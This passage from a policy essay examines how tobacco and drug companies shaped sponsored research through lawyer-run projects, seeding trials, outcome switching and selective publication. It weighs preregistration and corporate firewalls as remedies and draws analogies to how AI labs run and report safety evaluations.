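The two programmes are the closest the tobacco records come to isolating the effect of who is in charge. The same companies funded both through the same council in the same years, and scientists in both could publish what they liked. The main difference was that scientists ranked the proposals in one and lawyers picked them in the other. Gehan did not compare the two programmes' findings, so his report can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. It does establish that lawyers who wanted to win arguments had their own research budget inside a body the public knew for its independent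 board.

The lawyers' influence went well beyond that budget. English scientists who visited in 1964 described a committee of lawyers, later called the Committee of Counsel, that set the industry's policy on research and public relations as well as legal matters, and reported directly to the company presidents. It also cleared papers, including the research council's annual report. In a later federal case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler lists it among the committees of the Tobacco Institute, so the lawyers who checked what the research council published belonged to the industry's lobbying body.

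### How the industry used the council

A 1978 memo by Robert Seligman, a Philip Morris executive, records one of the industry's outside lawyers explaining the council's purpose. The lawyer said it had supplied spokesmen for congressional hearings and technical information for trials, and that the money spent on it gave the industry a base for introducing witnesses. Alexander Spears, the research director at Lorillard, had written to his chief executive in 1974 that the companies had historically chosen their joint research programmes for public relations, political and litigation purposes, and that the programmes had given them some protection from public and political attack.

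A handwritten note in Lorillard's files calls the council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy". Addison Yeaman, a chairman of the council and former general counsel of Brown and Williamson, probably wrote it. The council could protect the industry only if outsiders respected it, and they had reason to, because its board included eminent scientists who mostly made honest decisions. So the firewall around the grants probably made the advocacy more effective.

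### Research that the companies stopped or hid

The council did no research itself, and its board had no say over the companies' own laboratories. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, referred to a "gentlemans agreement" among the companies not to do biological experiments on tobacco smoke in-house. According to a memo from British American Tobacco (BAT), R.J. Reynolds did some anyway, the president of Philip Morris complained to the president of Reynolds, and Reynolds closed its biology section in a sudden reorganisation.

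Research managers could be as cautious as lawyers. In 1980 Seligman sent Spears a list of possible topics for joint research and a second list headed "Subjects To Be Avoided". The second list included new tests for whether a substance causes cancer and attempts to relate human disease to smoking.

The companies also had a way to hide existing research. Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally confidential, and in 1979 a lawyer at Brown and Williamson proposed using this rule to protect scientific material sent by BAT. Under his plan, BAT would send its documents without separating out those related to litigation. Kenneth Fitzpatrick, the Minnesota judge, objected to the general practice. He did not think a company should be able to use the health research that suited it in advertising and claim lawyer-client confidentiality for the rest.

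### What the companies knew

On their 1958 tour, the British visitors found that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds, described the evidence against cigarette smoke as overwhelming and the contrary evidence as scant. That year the Tobacco Institute said in a press release that scientists did not yet know the causes of cancer.

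The industry kept this up for decades by applying a double standard of proof, which one of its own advisers criticized. In 1979 the Tobacco Institute circulated *The Continuing Controversy*, a report suggesting that other factors might explain smokers' diseases. P. N. Lee, writing for BAT, pointed out that heavy smokers get lung cancer at 20 or more times the rate of non-smokers. Any other factor that explained this would need at least as strong an association with lung cancer and would also have to be closely correlated with smoking. A factor that only doubled the risk could not explain the difference, even if every heavy smoker had it and no non-smoker did. Lee called the institute's approach "blatantly unscientific" because it never asked how large the other effects were and accepted evidence for them that it would have rejected for smoking.

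### Reviews of passive smoking

From the 1970s the debate shifted to the risks of secondhand smoke. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry influenced how researchers collected, interpreted and spread data on those risks, much as it had done with smoking in the 1950s.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 1998. They had assessors score the articles' quality and identified authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Thirty-nine of the reviews, or 37 per cent, concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of them.

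| | Not harmful | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Other authors | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 for industry-affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality, topic and year, and whether they had been peer reviewed, the ratio was still 88.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm, but even its lower end is a large effect. None of the other factors made a detectable difference.

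This sponsorship effect is far stronger than the one in drug trials, perhaps because reviewers have so much freedom to decide which studies count. The industry may have changed the reviewers' minds, or it may have looked for scientists who already thought passive smoking harmless. The special projects make the second explanation quite plausible, since a sponsor that chooses sympathetic researchers can leave them alone afterwards. Barnes and Bero did not study who reported to whom, so their odds ratio can't be evidence about combined roles.

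The industry could also draw a favourable conclusion that the data didn't require. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* includes a reanalysis of an industry-backed study of people's exposure to second-hand smoke. Separating the results by the smoking policy in force leads to different conclusions from those the industry and its consultants reported.

### United States v. Philip Morris

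In September 1999 the federal government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two industry bodies under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the defendants had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged.

In her introduction, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), the judge wrote that lawyers played "an absolutely central role" at every stage. They told scientists what research to do and what to avoid. They vetted scientific papers as well as publicity material, and they used research grants to subsidise friendly witnesses, whose links to the industry they often hid. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes direct evidence of distortion, a finding that the companies suppressed and terminated research to maintain their public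 positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation.

Kessler also called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle", as quoted by Tobacco Tactics. This is compatible with Gehan's view of the grants, because the industry could use honest studies in a dishonest campaign. Gehan was considering how the board chose its studies, while Kessler was considering what the industry did with the whole organisation.

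In 2009, an appeals court upheld the liability ruling for every defendant except the council and the institute, which had both disbanded, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The surviving records may well understate what happened. Kessler found that the companies had destroyed documents, and during the case she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives and officers had broken her order to preserve evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

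### Whether the separation failed

Keeping research and public relations in separate bodies was some help for the board's grants, contrary to the usual lesson that separation is no help while the same people control both. Scientists ranked the proposals, and grantees published findings that hurt the industry and that the Surgeon General used. The separation did not extend to the special projects, the companies' own laboratories or the industry's public statements, where the company heads or their lawyers had the last word and no scientific board could overrule them.

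Shared control may not be the whole explanation either. Britain's Tobacco Research Council also answered to the manufacturers, who did not accept that smoking had been proved to cause lung cancer. Yet G. F. Todd of the council wrote in 1967 that it treated the causal link as a working hypothesis in its research. Scientists at Liggett and Lorillard told the 1964 visitors that the British research was on the right basis and the American research was largely without value. The visitors were English, and national pride may have influenced their report.

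The difference may have come from the American courts. The American companies had faced at least one pending smoking lawsuit at all times since 1954, and an admission could have cost them dearly. In 1980, when BAT considered conceding that smoking causes disease, an internal paper described "the American legal position" as a severe constraint. If the legal threat explains the difference, a company facing less of it could control its researchers just as tightly and distort their work less.

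### An AI lab that publicises danger

Some of the tobacco methods would work in any company that studies its own product. A policy chief at an AI lab could let every researcher publish freely and still shape the evidence by choosing whom to fund and which work to continue. AI companies can also use legal confidentiality, and Meta's lawyers have been accused of steering researchers away from sensitive data about children, which would resemble the tobacco lawyers' conduct. A respected outside board might make a lab's claims more persuasive even if it had no power over the most important research.

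The cigarette companies needed only to create doubt about a danger, and almost any research could do that as long as they could keep calling for more. In 1983 Reynolds advertised that nearly three decades of research had failed to prove that smoking causes cancer. An AI lab that wants to alarm officials needs a particular result, such as a model breaking into a network, and can't get far with sound but irrelevant studies. Any exaggeration is therefore more likely to be in the design of that test or the wording of the report. The tobacco strategy would suit the same lab much better if it wanted to play down a danger, such as harm to its chatbot's users.

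The cigarette companies also denied in public what their own scientists accepted in private. A lab that warns of danger would be doing the equivalent if its researchers called a model harmless in internal memos while its executives told legislators to fear it. Jensen Huang would need evidence like that to support his charge that Dario Amodei scares lawmakers to capture the regulators, because without it, an alarming claim that turns out to be wrong could be an honest mistake.

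Epidemiologists could study the harms of smoking without the cigarette companies' permission by comparing smokers with non-smokers. By 1964 the Surgeon General had enough evidence to conclude that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody outside an AI lab can study an unreleased model without the lab's permission, so distorted safety research could go uncorrected for longer than the tobacco industry's did, at least until release.

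## Drug trials that answered to marketing departments

Tobacco companies paid for research and lobbying through separate bodies, but some drug companies have let commercial staff run clinical trials. That is closer to a combined role at an AI lab because the people who want to persuade also produce the evidence. Lawsuits led to the release of company files on two such trials, Merck's ADVANTAGE and Parke-Davis's STEPS. Drug research also has much broader statistics than tobacco research on how often results favor the sponsor's product, although these don't show which department ran each trial.

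### Merck's ADVANTAGE trial

In March 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was about to approve Merck's new painkiller, Vioxx. Merck had prepared a trial called ADVANTAGE, whose stated purpose was to test whether people with osteoarthritis tolerated Vioxx better than naproxen, an older drug. The trial enrolled 5,557 patients through 600 primary-care doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug maker Merck’s marketing project passed off as research, physicians say* (2008). Over three months, 5.9 per cent of patients on Vioxx stopped taking it, compared with 8.1 per cent of those on naproxen. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the result in 2003.

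Five years later the same journal published a very different account of the trial. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) used internal documents to argue that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial for marketing purposes and had collected, analysed and disseminated the data. They also found that Merck had hidden this from the patients, the doctors and the ethics review boards. They define a seeding trial as a study that a company designs to look as if it answers a scientific question but that mainly serves marketing.

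In a seeding trial, a drug company recruits hundreds of doctors and pays each of them to enrol a few patients, so that they get into the habit of prescribing the drug. Sox and Rennie (2008), in *Seeding Trials*, point out that a few large medical centres could answer the same research question much more efficiently. But hundreds of doctors would then get neither experience of the drug nor the flattering title of "investigator", which may encourage them to praise the drug to colleagues.

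Merck's marketing and sales staff nominated the 600 doctors, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the company then monitored what they prescribed. Kevin Hill told the psychiatrist Carlat (2008) in an interview that six months after the launch, Merck found them prescribing significantly more Vioxx than a control group of doctors. So the doctors were subjects of an experiment themselves without having been told.

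*Bad seed* (2008), an article for members of ethics boards, quotes two of the documents. One, a form nominating marketing employees for an internal award, lists "accelerate uptake of Vioxx" as an objective of the trial. In the other, an employee wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents".

### Merck's reply, and who was in charge

Merck denied all this. Jonathan Edelman, an executive at its research laboratories, said in the same article that the company's medical and scientific affairs department had designed and run the trial, and that the heads of clinical research, biostatistics and regulatory affairs had approved it. He said the award form merely praised marketing staff for making good use of the research, and that a public affairs employee who didn't understand the term "seeding" had written the memo that used it.

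Even if Edelman is right, the trial and the sales campaign were organisationally close. The department he credits was part of Merck's US Human Health division. In a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM&M, Merck complained that critics failed to distinguish between that division's scientific research and marketing departments. So by Merck's account, both departments were under the head of the division. The dispute is about which of the two was in charge of the trial.

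Merck also had a separate research organisation, and its head, Edward Scolnick, criticised the ADVANTAGE trial. He called such studies "intellectually redundant" and "extremely dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times. He feared, in part, that the findings would invite FDA scrutiny and open a "Pandora's Box" for the company's researchers. Edelman maintained that Scolnick's memo concerned the trial's cardiovascular results rather than its research question. If so, Scolnick may have been worried partly because a trial close to marketing was producing awkward safety data. Managers of a separate research organisation can have their own reasons to want safety problems left unexamined.

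The clearest distortion is in a 2003 paper on a trial of Merck's drug Vioxx. The paper omitted the deaths of some participants, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine. The paper's first author, the rheumatologist Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft before sending it to him. Asked about one of the deaths, he said he had relied on the cardiovascular data the company gave him. His account doesn't establish whether marketers or scientists left the deaths out. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after researchers had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

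Hill thought the science behind ADVANTAGE was sound. He objected in *Bad seed* that Merck had already studied how well patients' stomachs tolerated Vioxx and had a better trial, VIGOR, under way, so no real scientific disagreement remained to be settled. Edelman replied that nobody had yet compared Vioxx in general practice with its most commonly used rival.

Sox and Rennie, both journal editors, wondered whether a sponsor's motive should matter at all. A trial that answers an important open question might be worth running even if the sponsor only wants to sell more of its drug, while a trial of a settled question exposes patients to risk without teaching anyone anything new. They suggested that ethics boards and doctors ask whether the question is still open, which is easier to check than the sponsor's intentions. The same test would suit an AI lab whose policy chief commissions a study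 because it would be useful at a hearing, since the study could still be worth doing if nobody knew the answer.

### Parke-Davis's STEPS trial

STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, was much cruder. Parke-Davis, which later became part of Pfizer, sold the drug as Neurontin. The trial's stated aim was to study the drug's safety, effectiveness and best dose in patients whose seizures other drugs did not fully control. It recruited 772 doctors and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per doctor, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*. It had no comparison group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking.

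Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross reconstructed the trial in 2011 from documents disclosed in an earlier lawsuit. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* summarises their findings. The company deliberately chose doctors with little or no experience of clinical trials and trained them poorly. Its sales representatives recorded data on individual patients and sat in on appointments, where they promoted Neurontin and blocked the use of competing drugs. One ethics board rejected the trial twice because its entry criteria and outcome measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion.

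The marketing department measured changes in prescribing much more carefully than the study measured medical outcomes. It found that prescriptions of Neurontin rose by 38 per cent after doctors attended an introductory briefing, and that the average dose rose by 10 per cent. It also used a control group, which the medical study lacked, and found that the participating doctors prescribed more while neurologists outside the trial did not. The department did these analyses before the company had released any results from the trial, as Psychiatric News notes, so those results can't have persuaded the doctors.

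This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided attention would predict. Parke-Davis could count prescriptions within months, but nobody would have rewarded the sales staff for learning something about epilepsy. STEPS did lead to two journal articles, both generally supportive of the drug. When MDedge asked Pfizer about the trial, a spokesman defended Neurontin's safety and effectiveness.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a trial is a seeding trial without internal files. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* describes a suspicious case in Norway, where around 400 family doctors each enrolled a handful of patients to test an expensive new heartburn drug. The trial had many features typical of seeding trials, including an open design and more patients than it seemed to need, but some legitimate trials have them too.

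An AI company could do something similar with officials. It might invite fifty legislative aides to "help test" a model, giving each a few hours to use it and a friendly researcher to explain its dangers. The company could then judge the exercise by what the legislators they work for later said about its preferred bill, regardless of what the aides learned about the model.

### Changed outcomes in the gabapentin trials

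Parke-Davis and Pfizer also sponsored trials of gabapentin for uses the FDA had not approved, such as preventing migraine and treating bipolar disorder. A trial's protocol, the plan that researchers write before they begin, normally names at least one primary outcome, the main measure of whether the drug works. Choosing it in advance matters because a useless drug will look good on some measure if researchers try enough of them. If they test ten unrelated outcomes, and count as a success any result that chance alone would produce 5 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one false success is

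1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In 2009 Swaroop Vedula, Lisa Bero and two colleagues compared the protocols of 20 of these trials with what the companies had published. Twelve had led to published reports, and in eight of those the primary outcome differed from the one in the internal documents. According to a summary by Hugentobler (2010), the twelve protocols contained 21 primary outcomes, of which the published reports omitted six and presented four as secondary. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the published reports, 12 were new.

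Pfizer said that it had never tried to mislead doctors and that the review was biased and poorly done. Johnson (2009) reported for the Associated Press that one of the review's authors was an expert witness for people suing the company and another had received fees from their lawyers. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), who had run one of the trials, denied introducing any new primary outcomes. Vedula and her co-authors couldn't tell who had made the changes, because some of the published reports' authors did not work for the companies.

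### What the marketing staff wrote to each other

Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) later came closer to establishing who had made such decisions. Their study, *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, examined more than 20,000 pages of internal company documents from the same lawsuit. Before running the trials, the company had compared two ways to make money from each new use of the drug. It could seek FDA approval or follow what it called a publication strategy, which meant running trials and spreading the results through medical journals. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but companies generally can't advertise it for those uses. The July 1996 assessment for migraine recommended the publication strategy because the patent would soon expire, and advised publishing the results "if positive".

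One trial compared three doses of gabapentin with a placebo for nerve pain in people with diabetes. By February 2000 the company had a report showing no statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome. Marketing staff wanted two favourable studies to appear first, and a senior marketing manager wrote that they were "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company first submitted a paper on the trial in March 2002, and two journals rejected it. The results first appeared in January 2003, in a review that pooled five trials and claimed an overall benefit. The review didn't mention the medical writing firm that had drafted it.

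Until then, doctors who didn't know that the diabetes trial had taken place could not do what buyers do in Grossman's theory and treat the company's silence as bad news.

The company took even longer to publish another unfavourable trial, on nerve pain after surgery or injury. It knew the results by September 2001, but they did not appear in full until August 2008, although the lead investigator had been keen to publish. The delay was partly deliberate, since staff discussed publishing the two negative studies as far apart as possible.

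Marketing also had a formal role in the wording of manuscripts. Under a 2002 procedure, a team with members from the medical and marketing divisions coordinated each manuscript from Pfizer's foreign affiliates. A committee then reviewed the manuscripts, partly to ensure that they were "in-line with current product messages". Vedula and colleagues found spin in the publications from eight of the 12 trials they examined. In one email exchange, titled "spinning Serpell" after the lead investigator, staff asked how to make an unfavourable comparison sound better than it looked on the graphs.

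These emails are better evidence about reporting lines than anything in the ADVANTAGE files, because they record commercial staff deciding when a result should appear and giving their reason. They don't show how much sooner the results would have appeared without marketing's influence. Vedula and colleagues also said they couldn't be certain that the discussions had caused the biases they observed, and that other researchers had found reporting biases in trials by non-profit bodies.

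### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Researchers can measure selective reporting without internal emails if someone outside the company has a complete list of the trials. The FDA has such a list for drugs, because companies must register with it in advance every trial they intend to use to support an application.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* covers 74 FDA-reviewed trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched the medical literature for each trial and compared the published result with the FDA's judgement.

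| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published report would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51 per cent. The 11 reports that turned an unfavourable trial into a positive one presented some other result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine of those reports left out the real primary outcome altogether.

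Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better the drugs looked as a result. They measured effect size, the number of standard deviations between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on a placebo. It averaged 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32 per cent, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. Each drug still beat the placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

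Their figures also allow a rough split of the exaggeration. The published trials had an average effect of 0.37 in the FDA's data, so leaving out the other trials accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest, from 0.37 to 0.41, comes from how the published reports presented their results. Omission therefore accounts for somewhat more of the exaggeration than presentation does. This is a problem for outsiders who want to check a company's claims, because even careful reading of the published reports can't reveal the missing trials.

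Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. All 74 trials had industry sponsors, so the study has no independent trials for comparison. It measures how far the published record departed from the full one, but not how much of the difference was due to commercial pressure.

As far as is publicly known, no regulator has an equivalent list of an AI lab's tests, with every test's methods fixed in advance. So nobody can calculate what share of a lab's dangerous-capability tests has been published, or whether the published ones are more alarming than the rest.

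### What industry funding does on average

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, compares industry-sponsored trials with others to see whether funding makes a difference. It combines 75 earlier papers on drugs and medical devices. The review was published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, and the 2017 version is still the current one, though its literature search ended in 2015.

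Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. The estimate seems fairly stable, since AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that an earlier version of the review put it at 1.24.

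The ratio for favourable conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83), which suggests spin. For side effects the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so we can't tell from these data whether sponsorship makes drugs look safer than they are. An AI lab's safety findings are more like findings about side effects than findings about benefits, and the evidence from medicine is weakest on side effects.

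Defenders of industry research often reply that companies run good trials, and the Cochrane review largely supports them on this point. It found no difference between industry and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, how well they followed patients up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Industry studies had better blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

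The finding on selective reporting is consistent with Turner and colleagues, who had no independent trials to compare with the companies' trials. If university researchers switch outcomes as often as companies do, evidence that companies do it doesn't show that they are worse.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for bias don't capture whatever favours the sponsor. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists places where they thought this bias could enter, including how the question is framed and how the conclusions are spun. The choice of comparator is an important part of the question. A company can test its new painkiller against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the old one, or against a dose of the old drug that is too low to work well. If the patients, doctors and statisticians then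 do everything properly, the trial will still pass every item on the checklist.

Some of the gap could also have an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, and a company may pay for one only when it has good reason to expect success. More of its trials would then favour its products even if it ran and reported each one honestly. The review attributes the gap to bias, but a difference in the share of favourable results can't by itself rule out this other explanation.

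A well-run red-team exercise at an AI lab therefore isn't enough to show that policy staff had no influence. They could have influenced which model the researchers compared the new one with, or which danger the researchers looked for, and an auditor who checked only the procedure would find nothing wrong.

### Why neither kind of evidence settles the matter

The Cochrane review doesn't distinguish trials run by a company's scientists from trials run by its marketers, so it can't show whether marketing control makes research worse. Suppose that 64 per cent of all industry trials favour the sponsor. The rate might be 64 per cent in every department. Or research departments might run three quarters of the trials and get favourable results in 60 per cent, while marketing departments run the rest and get favourable results in 76 per cent. The total would be the same in both cases, but the reporting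 line would matter only in the second.

Internal documents do name the departments involved, but these cases became public only because people sued over a drug. Hill's team searched about a million documents from the Vioxx lawsuits, reviewed some 2,000 and found about 100 that were relevant to seeding trials. They did the original work as paid consultants to the plaintiffs. Two of that team, Egilman and Ross, also wrote the account of STEPS, so the two best-documented cases are not independent of each other. These limits don't make the emails less authentic, but they do mean the emails can't show how common such trials are, or how often a marketing department ran a trial without interfering with the results.

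Statistics like Cochrane's might be even less informative about AI labs. Drug marketers nearly all push results in the same direction, so their influence adds up across companies. If one lab exaggerated danger and another played it down, an average of the two could show no bias.

Research on reporting lines would need to compare trials that marketing staff controlled with trials that scientists controlled at the same company, and check both against their original protocols. The gabapentin files show that checking trials against their protocols is possible. The dispute over ADVANTAGE suggests that establishing who controlled a trial would be harder, since Merck and its critics could not agree on which department had run it.

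## Rules meant to keep testing apart from promotion, and their results

Without a lawsuit that made the original protocols public, researchers could not have shown that the makers of gabapentin had changed their trials' main outcomes. Medicine has since tried to make it routine to check trials against their original plans, by getting researchers to publish those plans before they know the results. Companies and governments have also tried to separate testing from promotion, either with a firewall inside one organisation or by moving the work to another. Publishing plans seems to help, although the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. There is much less evidence on separation.

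### Publishing the plan first

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's design and main outcome before anyone knows its results. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. An entry gives the trial's purpose, design, who can take part and which outcomes the researchers will measure. Readers can then check whether the published paper reports the outcome the researchers originally chose. They can also notice if a registered trial's results never appear.

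Registration spread slowly at first. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that researchers would have to register a trial in advance to publish it. The next year the registration rate rose by 73 per cent in five months, according to a 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then legally required registration for many drug and device trials and added a public database of results. Sponsors generally must submit a trial's results within a year of its end, whatever those results are. This requirement doesn't cover Phase 1 trials, the small early trials that mainly check whether a drug is safe enough to study further.

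### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from picking a flattering outcome afterwards, registered trials should report success less often. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. All the trials published from 2000 onward had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

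| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000, unregistered | Published from 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57 per cent before registration to 8 per cent after it. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48 to 56 per cent) would have looked successful, depending on whether the twelve include the two that showed a benefit on their main measure. That is close to the rate before registration.

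Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall in successes. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective rivals doesn't seem to explain it. Industry money can't easily explain it either, because drug companies contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, which one would expect to produce more successes. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80 per cent of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall.

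Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list were first funded before 2000, when the register opened, so researchers probably registered many of them after the trials had started. Registration came too late to improve the design of those trials, so if it affected them, it probably did so by making it harder to swap outcomes at the end.

The institute that paid for these trials had no drug to sell. If researchers still picked their best outcomes to report, some of this distortion does not depend on who manages them. An AI lab would then have reason to preregister its tests even if its researchers had no role in policy advocacy.

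### Newer antidepressants

Turner and colleagues checked published results against a better standard, the FDA's own file on each trial, as they had in their earlier study of 74 antidepressant trials. In 2022 they added 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of these trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 that were not positive, journals reported seven (47 per cent) as not positive, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs.

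The drugs still looked better in the journals than in the FDA's files, with an average effect size of 0.29 instead of 0.24, but this gap was half the gap for the older drugs. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though those doses had done well in trials, so there were fewer poor results to hide.

Their table of trials also gives registry numbers, which allow a more direct comparison than the one between old and new drugs. Eight of the 15 unfavourable trials have a registry number. All eight were published in a journal, six of them accurately. Of the seven without a number, only one was published in a journal. This pattern would be expected if registration works, but the seven trials concern only two of the drugs, so the habits of those drugs' makers could also explain it. Companies may also have been more willing to register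 trials they already planned to publish.

Registration did not prevent spin. The other two registered trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, had failed. A single article pooled their data and used a different method of accounting for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, but would not have been under the original method. The article also reported the separate failures, but only from the fifth page of its results.

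The comparison between older and newer drugs can't isolate the effect of the new rules, because much else changed at the same time. Turner and colleagues think the rules probably played a major part, but add that lawsuits, critical studies and a public scorecard of drug companies might have brought much of the improvement without them. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to leave unpublished. The study covers only whether drugs work, so it can't show that companies became more open about harms.

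Some journals have gone further with a format called Registered Reports, in which reviewers decide whether to publish a study before the researchers run it, so the result can't affect the decision. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### A reporting law with little enforcement

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the trials most likely to fall under the reporting law had no results in the database. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whom had run publicly funded trials, but it asked only for voluntary compliance. The law provides for fines, but according to Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion uncollected by 2022.

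The value of a 70 per cent reporting rate depends on which trials are missing, even if it seems respectable for a law that is rarely enforced. Suppose 50 of 100 trials are favourable and the 30 missing ones are all unfavourable. The database would then show 50 successes in 70 trials, or 71 per cent. If the missing trials were a random selection, it would show about 50 per cent, the correct rate.

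An AI lab could register its tests by recording the model, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before a red team starts. But a lab can repeat many tests overnight, while repeating a drug trial takes years and new patients. The lab could therefore try a test privately and then register whichever version gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, a register of AI tests would need a log of every run that an outsider could inspect. Publishing the plans might also help attackers or let the test questions leak into a model's training data, so the lab could deposit a sealed copy with an outside body and release it later.

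### Firewalls in corporate integrity agreements

Corporate integrity agreements are meant to change which employees may do certain work, whereas registration leaves the same people in charge of the research. Under these contracts, a company that has settled a fraud case accepts several years of supervision by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG). A firewall in such an agreement keeps sales staff out of decisions that should rest on medical grounds. For example, it might allow only medical staff to answer doctors' questions about unapproved uses, or keep marketing staff from deciding on education grants.

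Pfizer has signed several of these agreements, including one that came with the settlement over gabapentin. In that agreement, Pfizer promised clear policies and close monitoring of unapproved uses. But *Pfizer Will Monitor Off-Label Drug Use And Report To IG*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, noted that the agreement did not define which activities it prohibited or permitted.

In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal promotion of other drugs, which the Justice Department (2009) described as its largest health care fraud settlement. Under the agreement that followed, Pfizer's compliance officer had to report directly to the chief executive instead of the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. A lawyer for the inspector general said this should remove conflicts of interest and keep the company's lawyers from editing the reports it owed the government, according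 to the ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*. People object to combined roles at AI labs for much the same reason.

The agreement also required monitoring. Lawyers or compliance staff had to spend whole days with sales representatives and sit in on all their meetings with doctors, and the company had to monitor the publications, consulting deals and grants that its headquarters arranged (quoted in MM+M, *Pfizer settles for record-breaking $2.3B*, 2009). It also had to assess the need for its publications and review how it paid its sales representatives (Pink Sheet, *Pfizer's Record-Breaking $2.3 Bil. Settlement with DoJ Imposes New Restrictions*, 2009). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports reviewing pay, because a firewall is easier to maintain when employees don't earn bonuses for getting around it.

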